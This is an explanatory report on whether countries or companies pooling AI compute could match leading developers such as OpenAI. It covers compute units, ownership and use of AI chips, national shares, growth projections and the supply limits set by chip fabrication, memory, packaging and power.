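# Could a coalition pooling compute or chips rival a leading AI developer?

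## What does it mean to pool compute and to rival a leading AI developer?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised computer chips, in numbers that only a handful of organisations can afford. This computing capacity is called compute. A leading developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind whose models are at or near the best available, needs more of it every year. Several authors have urged the countries and companies that trail the leaders to combine their resources and compete. Whether that could work depends a lot on what combining and competing mean. Combining compute can mean anything from lending a university a few weeks of machine time to founding a company with ten governments as shareholders.

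### Chips, clusters and units

Training or running a language model means multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do many of these calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a project at the frontier needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of them.

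No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so engineers wire many together. Nvidia's standard cabinet, or rack, holds 72 of its Blackwell chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks fill a building, and neighbouring buildings can work together as one compute cluster. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, which limits how far apart they can be. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the reach of a cluster at about 20 miles. A hundred thousand chips spread across ten countries may therefore be less useful than the same number on one campus.

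Companies disclose their compute in different units, so it helps to know how to convert between them. The smallest unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes, and the speed of a chip is the number it can do per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

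Whole fleets are measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. A fleet's H100e is the number of chips multiplied by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do in a second, divided by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion (8-bit describes how coarsely the chip stores each number). Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform Grok 4's total training operations in about a month. Real clusters are much slower because chips wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed for the main phase of training, so the same work would take several months.

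H100e measures only arithmetic. Running a finished model also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e can serve very different numbers of users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Data-centre owners usually talk in gigawatts of electrical power. This is the most ambiguous of the units, because the figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole site with its cooling. Epoch AI puts the power of a whole site 20 to 50 per cent above that of its computing equipment. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without specifying which it meant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes the figure covers computing equipment, uses Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips OpenAI probably added each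 year, and arrives at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the figure covered the whole site, the estimate would be just over one million. Any comparison between a coalition and a leader is subject to this kind of error. Gigawatts are easy to convert into money, though. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

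### What developers spend compute on

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, follows a long period of research. Researchers first test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, do trial runs to reduce the risk of the final one, and train models that nobody outside the company sees. Research compute covers all of this work and the final run, though news coverage tends to treat the final run alone as the cost of a model. The remaining compute goes to inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests or do work.

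Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final training runs of its released models. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The spending totals come from stock-market filings for the Chinese developers and from press reports for OpenAI, while the cost of the final runs is an estimate in all three cases. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does.

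A coalition that has to do its own research would need to spend four to ten times the headline cost of a training run. But a developer that can see what already works elsewhere may be able to skip much of that research, which would bring its total cost closer to that of the final run. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this second possibility but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

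AI developers have to split their chips between research and inference for customers. A new joint effort with no customers could use all its chips for research, which would be an advantage for a year or two, but it would have no sales to pay for the next round of chips.

### Owning, renting and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Most of the owners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that even OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

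A developer cannot necessarily use all of its parent company's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business. A developer may also earn money from chips it cannot redirect. For example, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI probably cannot use those chips for research instead.

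A chip's location can also differ from where its owner or user is based. In Epoch AI's table of large data centres, SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX) owns the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic uses it. The cloud firm Nscale owns a campus at Sines, in Portugal, and Microsoft uses it. A count of Europe's compute by location would include Sines, even though an American company uses its chips. A coalition could therefore count its compute in at least three ways: the chips on its members' soil, the chips its members own, or the chips its members could assign to a joint project. The last total is the one that matters for training a model, and it is probably by far the smallest, because long rental contracts tie up capacity for years.

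### Four kinds of pooling

Pooling means putting compute, or the money to buy it, under a shared plan. The lightest form is lending machine time, where owners keep their computers but give a common project some hours on them. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes a group of AI labs and cloud providers that did this for Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland. Lending is quick to arrange and needs no new institution, but the hours may be spread over several sites, and a lender can take its machines back if it has urgent work of its own.

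Partners can also buy chips jointly. The best-known example is commercial. Quartz (2026) describes Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, as a joint venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with about seven gigawatts planned and an estimated investment above $400 billion. OpenAI gets to use Stargate's machines, whereas states that bought a cluster together would have to negotiate who could use it. They would also need a willing seller, and chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill.

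Leasing and merging move existing compute from one company to another. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. This is the most developed example of leasing between AI companies, but it is not encouraging for anyone hoping that lagging companies will pool their compute, because the compute went to leading developers. A merger goes further by putting the chips under one management permanently. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was such a merger, though it combined a rocket company with an AI developer rather than two AI developers.

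The most ambitious form of pooling is a single joint developer with its own staff, chips and research plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", its name for advanced economies other than the United States and China (most authors say middle powers). The Paris Peace Forum, presenting the proposal, says such countries could feasibly build competitive models if they combined compute, talent and data. The blueprint's precedents are CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states fund together, and Airbus, which European governments set up in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Taylor and Tan also cite Airbus. CERN and Airbus show that states can run a large technical project together for decades, but neither had to move nearly as fast as AI developers do, because CERN has no competitor taking its customers and an airliner design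 sells for decades.

These forms differ mostly in who decides how the compute is used. A lender or co-buyer can still veto what happens on its share of the machines, while a merged company or joint developer can stop one experiment and give its chips to another the next day. Because most research compute goes to experiments, that freedom is probably more valuable than it seems.

### Three standards of rivalry

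Whether a coalition could rival OpenAI depends on how long it has to keep matching OpenAI's models. The easiest standard is to match once, by producing a model as good as the best one available on a given date. The coalition then needs only enough compute for one large training run and the experiments that support it, and can stop afterward.

A harder standard is a fixed lag, where the coalition stays a steady few months behind the leader. Developers that aim for this at lower cost are often called fast followers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, suggest how long the lag might be. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That is one measurement of one kind of skill, so it doesn't show that the gap is constant.

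The hardest standard to meet is keeping pace, which means matching the leader year after year. It is the standard that matters for a coalition that wants to keep its customers or bargaining power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that frontier capabilities tend to become widely available in less than a year, and that a company can hardly keep a market advantage without improving its model.

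Keeping pace with the leading AI developers is expensive because their spending on compute is already high and growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the leaders will take a growing share of the world's chips, and a coalition would have to do the same to keep pace. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

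Staying a fixed time behind the leader only partly avoids this race. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With equally good methods, a developer six months behind needs about 45 per cent of the leader's compute (one divided by the square root of five), and one a year behind needs 20 per cent. The follower therefore needs less compute than the leader, but its needs grow just as fast unless copying or better methods reduce them.

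Suppose a coalition had set out in 2025 to match Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates xAI trained on about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A cluster of that size would cost about $4 billion, assuming OpenAI's ratio of roughly 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt and a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. Ten mid-sized governments could afford that together. If the coalition built the cluster and trained a model as good as Grok 4, it would have matched a leading developer once.

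Two years later, after two rounds of fivefold growth, the largest run needs about 2.5 million H100e, though Epoch AI notes that the number could be lower because developers may train for longer. The coalition's cluster is now 4 per cent of the size it needs to keep pace. Staying six months behind would take about 1.1 million H100e, eleven times what it has. Chip performance per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years, so 25 times the compute costs about 14 times as much, which brings the price of a competitive cluster to nearly $60 billion. These rough estimates exclude experiments, which at OpenAI cost about nine times as much as the final runs. The coalition's old chips would still work in 2027, and its model would still be as good as Grok 4.

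## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, two hundred times that of the cluster in the Grok 4 example. A coalition could start much faster if it could get some of these chips instead of waiting for new ones. But five American companies own most of them, and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are using a growing share of them.

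### Tracing chips to their owners

Chipmakers don't publish lists of who bought what, so researchers have to estimate ownership from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) first estimates how many chips each maker sold, mostly from the maker's revenue and average chip prices, and then assigns those chips to owners.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner, because through 2025 the two companies kept their own chips and rented out time on them. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign, because Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, and compares the result with what each company spent on buildings and equipment.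 It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each. Because the largest buyers probably pay 5 to 10 per cent less per chip, Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent.

Google owned the most AI compute by a wide margin at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. The five hyperscalers together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The true share may be slightly higher, since Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

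Much of that rise probably came from Google's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew nearly fourfold, from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later, while the world total tripled. By contrast, customers outside the top five led Nvidia's growth in the last quarter of 2025.

The ownership series stops there and may already be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Google won't own all of these. Anthropic, a leading developer that also rents compute, had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs by early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 per cent of that year's production.

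### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each owner's share. It equals 1 if a single owner has everything and 0.01 if a hundred owners have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to picture.

The table applies this to the seven largest owners for which estimates exist, using the rounded world total of 20 million H100e.

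| Owner, end of 2025 | Compute (million H100e) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 0.0306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.0156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 0.0132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 0.0018 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 0.0008 |

The squares add up to 0.127. The remaining 21 per cent of the world's compute belongs to many other owners, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training compute in September 2025. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this share, but even if each of these owners were as large as CoreWeave, the index would rise only to 0.136. The world's AI compute is therefore about as concentrated as if seven or eight equal companies owned all of it. Google accounts for almost half of the index.

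Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent, or 3.3 million H100e, for everyone else. Much of this may belong to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. There are dozens of them, and CoreWeave, the largest, cites an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined.

A coalition of states would naturally start with some of these smaller owners. Nvidia sells to customers it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that are supposed to give a country outside the United States its own AI capacity. These customers brought in 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main countries. Taken at face value, this means they bought slightly more from Nvidia that year than Meta did. However, Epoch AI notes that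 "sovereign AI" is a marketing term without a clear definition, and that companies generally own these projects even though governments champion them. A government that wanted to use the chips in a joint project would therefore usually have to rent or buy them.

### What the leading developers use

Chips start running some time after a chipmaker sells them, because another company may have to build them into servers and a data centre operator then has to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if this delay averages three months, and about 12 million if it averages six.

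The next table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the compute available to the five largest American developers at that time. Each figure comes from a model run many times with different plausible inputs. The median is the middle result, and 90 per cent of the results fell inside the interval. The last column is the median divided by 16 million.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
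|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, probably the largest user, had only about a tenth of the world's running compute, or 15 per cent on the lower total of 12 million H100e. The other four companies, all American, together had 4.4 million H100e, 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Any two of them pooling everything would have had more than OpenAI, except the smallest pair, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI, which would have had 93 per cent as much. SpaceX has since leased its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic.

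Use is also less concentrated than ownership. The five developers in the table contribute 0.03 to the index. If no other user is larger than OpenAI, the index for users can't exceed 0.10, compared with at least 0.127 for owners.

### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI's figures are the most reliable of those for the three largest users, because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI separately calculated nearly the same total, 1.64 million H100e, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add as much as 25 per cent.

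The estimate for Anthropic comes from a less neutral source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, and it does use many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper. Anthropic's largest known site also supports the memo's figure. The campus Amazon built for it in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented large numbers of other chips.

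Google DeepMind's figure involves the most guessing. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent were running, which gives 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models took up 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which comes to 46 per cent overall, or 1.58 million H100e. The 35 and 57 per cent figures could both easily be wrong by a third, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

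The main unknown for Meta is how much of its compute goes to choosing ads and posts for users. The estimate gives Meta Superintelligence Labs about half of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e, plus a small amount of rented compute. SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count, since nearly all of them were at two Memphis sites that SpaceX has published details about. Even so, Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, slightly above the 615,000 in the published table.

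These uncertainties affect the ranking more than the total. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of running compute if 16 million H100e were running and 51 per cent if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half. The comparison leaves out the leading Chinese developers, which Epoch AI has not yet covered.

So perhaps half or more of the world's AI compute was used for something other than the work of these five developers. Some of it ran open-weight models, belonged to smaller developers of language models, generated images, or supported research in biology and robotics. A large part was used to choose what people see on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Meta takes in over $200 billion a year from advertising and credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Most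 of the Meta chips that might seem available to a coalition are therefore already in use.

A joint developer with no customers would also need to match only OpenAI's research compute, not its whole fleet. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving its products, according to Epoch AI, so its research compute at the end of that year was roughly 900,000 H100e. If 16 million H100e were running worldwide, a coalition could have matched that with about 5 or 6 per cent of them, though it would have needed to find owners willing to release that much compute.

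### The split between countries

A common estimate is that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent, the European Union under 5 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent. It appears, for example, in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, which credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve.

The American and Chinese figures match those in an older dataset of computer clusters, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the listed clusters' total performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, played only a marginal role.

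This split is based only on clusters that researchers could find. Epoch AI reportedly puts its dataset's coverage at 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The percentages are reliable only if the missing clusters are split the same way as the known ones, which is doubtful. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe.

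Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a better estimate by using customs records to track where chips went and adding the chips that China makes itself. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share is lower than in the cluster data, even though those data probably missed many Chinese clusters, so they must have missed an even larger proportion of the compute elsewhere.

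The ownership estimate of just over 5 per cent for Chinese companies excludes chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings the Chinese total to about 1.7 million H100e, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the chips sold. That is close to both the customs-based figure and what OpenAI alone was using. Neither count includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

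The data for Europe are thinner. *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario project on the continent's future in AI, assumes that Europe now has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 to 7 per cent in early 2025. Its database of known and announced sites puts European AI data centres at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI reported for itself a year earlier. If companies and governments complete most of the projects they have announced, Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, about ten times as much. Its share of the world's AI compute would still be just over 5 per cent, after rising to 8 per cent in 2028.

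The customs-based estimate puts 18 per cent of the world's compute outside the United States and China. That would be about 3.6 million H100e out of 20 million, twice what OpenAI was using. But American companies own some of these chips. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI own about 78 per cent of the world's compute, while only 72 per cent of it is in the United States, so American companies must own at least 6 per cent abroad. Owners from other countries would then have at most 12 per cent, or 2.4 million H100e. This ceiling is rough because the two datasets cover different periods and Chinese companies own some of the chips abroad. It suggests that if every company, university and government outside the United States and China had pooled its compute at the end of 2025 and used it for nothing else, together they would have had at most about 1.4 times as much as OpenAI.

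### How fast the leaders' share could grow

OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's. It roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this difference in growth continued. Suppose two developers together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI rounds these figures to a doubling and then about 80 per cent. A few months later the share would pass 100 per cent, which is impossible, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

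The result depends heavily on both growth rates. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the tripling assumed here. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year while the two developers' compute still quadrupled, their share would double in a year and a half and reach 80 per cent in three years. If the developers' compute only tripled each year, their share would take almost four years to double.

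Spending suggests that the world's compute will grow quickly again in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute budget for the year at $50 billion in sworn testimony, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, about as much as in all of 2025. The hyperscalers were increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year, which Epoch AI expects to roughly triple the world's compute again. Competition for chips has already raised the price of renting them by about 30 per cent.

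The projection is much less certain beyond 2026. It extends two years of data over five, and Epoch AI calls it naive. Much of the compute the leaders don't yet use is tied up in long contracts, so they may have to pay a lot to get it. World investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Once the leaders used most of the available chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if this investment more than doubled every year, even with chips getting cheaper. That would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

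Everyone else's compute could still grow while their share fell. In the illustration, all other users' combined compute grows to about eleven times its starting level in two and a half years, while the two leaders' grows to 32 times. A coalition could therefore buy many more chips every year and still fall further behind. The gap would stop widening only when the leaders' compute could no longer grow faster than chip production, and by then they might be using most of the world's chips.

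## Which firms control the supply of advanced chips, and what limits new supply?

A coalition that can't get enough existing compute has to buy new chips, which are in short supply. In August 2026, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling the next year, but that it could supply only about 70 per cent growth. That would leave about 15 per cent of demand unmet, though the true gap may be smaller because buyers tend to ask for more than they need during a shortage. By November, Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to 75 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but demand still exceeded supply.

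Nvidia can't increase the supply of AI chips alone, because it designs its chips but doesn't make them. Several other companies are needed to turn a design into a chip running in a data centre, and a shortage at any of them holds up the rest.

### Design

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the AI chips used outside China. Nvidia's share of advanced packaging, a late production step for nearly every AI chip, roughly indicates its share of their output. According to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, Nvidia has reserved more than half of the packaging capacity at TSMC, the main supplier.

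Design is probably the easiest stage to enter. It takes years and a large team of specialised engineers, but OpenAI has developed its own chip, called Jalapeño. A lack of designs did not limit output in 2026. But a newcomer still needs a factory to make its chips, and one company owns nearly all the suitable factories.

### Printing and fabrication

Factories print a chip's circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV machines, which it and its partners spent about two decades developing. It relies on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors that focus the light. Dependence on these two firms gives the Dutch and German governments some leverage, but an EUV machine is useless without a chipmaker that knows how to run it.

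TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Intel and Samsung as TSMC's only competitors at that level. Samsung has won some orders from Tesla and Nvidia, and Intel has the backing of the US government. Both have made chips for decades and still trail TSMC, so a coalition that started a new chipmaker could hardly expect to catch up within the few years that matter here.

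The scarcest product in 2026 was TSMC's 3-nanometre process (the number names a generation of technology and is not a measurement). Nvidia's Rubin chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use it, as do parts of AMD's newest chips and many of the processors and switches used alongside AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI products would take just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for about two years.

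TSMC is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines. It has to build more of them before it can install more machines, and it started late. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Its budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC therefore spends each year about what the competitive 2027 cluster in the Grok 4 example would cost, with staff and customers already in place.

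New factories will take time to add supply. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona plant and expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to United Daily News's *Eight Key Points from TSMC's Investor Conference* (2026). In October 2026 it was also planning another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC is the most experienced chipmaker and already operates in Tainan, but it still needs well over a year to go from planning a plant there to producing chips.

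TSMC could get wafers for AI chips more quickly by diverting them from smartphones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that diverting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could yield about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. That is about 3.5 million H100e, twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. However, diverting that many wafers was their extreme case, and each extra chip would also need memory.

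### Memory

An AI chip sits idle while it waits for data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Three companies supply HBM, and the table gives their shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Company | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 |
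|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 10% |

Samsung more than doubled its share of the HBM market in a year, but entering the market is much harder than gaining share within it. CXMT raised its share of ordinary DRAM from 4 to 10 per cent over the same period and still doesn't appear among the HBM suppliers. Chiam and colleagues report that even established manufacturers struggle to produce enough working parts of the newest generation, HBM4, at the speed Nvidia wants, which is about 11 gigabits a second through each connection.

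HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is heading towards four. Estimates from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up almost 9 per cent of world demand for DRAM in 2026, measured in bits. At three to one, that would take more than a fifth of all DRAM wafers.

Making more HBM therefore means making less of other memory, and prices for other memory have soared. Counterpoint Research found that the DRAM market was nearly five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Most of that growth must come from higher prices, since factories can't expand that fast. By early 2026 ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM or more so, so memory makers had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM unless AI customers offered to pay more. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in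 2027.

SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. That date deserves some caution, because customers who believe it will sign longer contracts with the company. But memory makers face the same lack of cleanrooms as TSMC, and weak phone sales won't free enough memory to make up for it. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free only about 3 per cent of the world's DRAM.

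### Packaging and networking

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one module. TSMC's version, CoWoS, and HBM were the tightest limits on supply in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. The 12 per cent figure also covers older 5-nanometre wafers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent for 2026. Still, the main limit seems to have moved from packaging to wafers.

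The packaging shortage eased because supply grew quickly. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. Investors expected the remaining shortfall to shrink from around 20 per cent in June 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Chipmakers can also send some of the work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun to use an alternative method from Intel.

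The finished modules then need switches and cables to work as one cluster. Nvidia sells its own equipment for linking chips within a rack and for linking racks, and its networking sales rose 18 per cent in one quarter of 2026. Broadcom sells competing switches. The newest switches are made on the same 3-nanometre production lines as the AI chips, so a shortage of wafers also limits the supply of networking equipment.

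### Sites and power

Chips also need a data centre with electricity. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It estimates that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 months in the United States, and between two and three years in most of the other countries, with Germany the slowest.

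One analysis concludes that finishing a site quickly matters more than anything else a government can influence. In its model, finishing a year late costs an American site $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. A coalition trying to match a leading developer would lose a far larger share, because training runs are growing fivefold a year and a cluster finished a year late would be a fifth of the size it needed to be.

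This emphasis on power seems to conflict with Chiam and colleagues' argument that chips became the main limit in 2026. They acknowledge that power and packaging held back construction in earlier years, but by March 2026 they believed the hyperscalers would have spent even more if they could have bought the chips. They had also asked every neocloud they knew to rent them a small cluster, and none had any capacity left.

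TSMC also checked whether its customers would have enough power to run its chips, since building new factories would be risky if they didn't. It sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supply, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that the cloud companies were ready, according to United Daily News's *TSMC Expects 2026 Revenue in US Dollars to Grow 44%* (2026). Wei was speaking to investors, who wanted that reassurance. But demand for chips also suggests that power is not the tighter limit worldwide. Customers are asking Nvidia for more chips than it can make, and Nvidia says that every cloud company it supplies is using its chips fully. If power were the tighter limit, customers would be delaying deliveries and chips would be piling up in warehouses.

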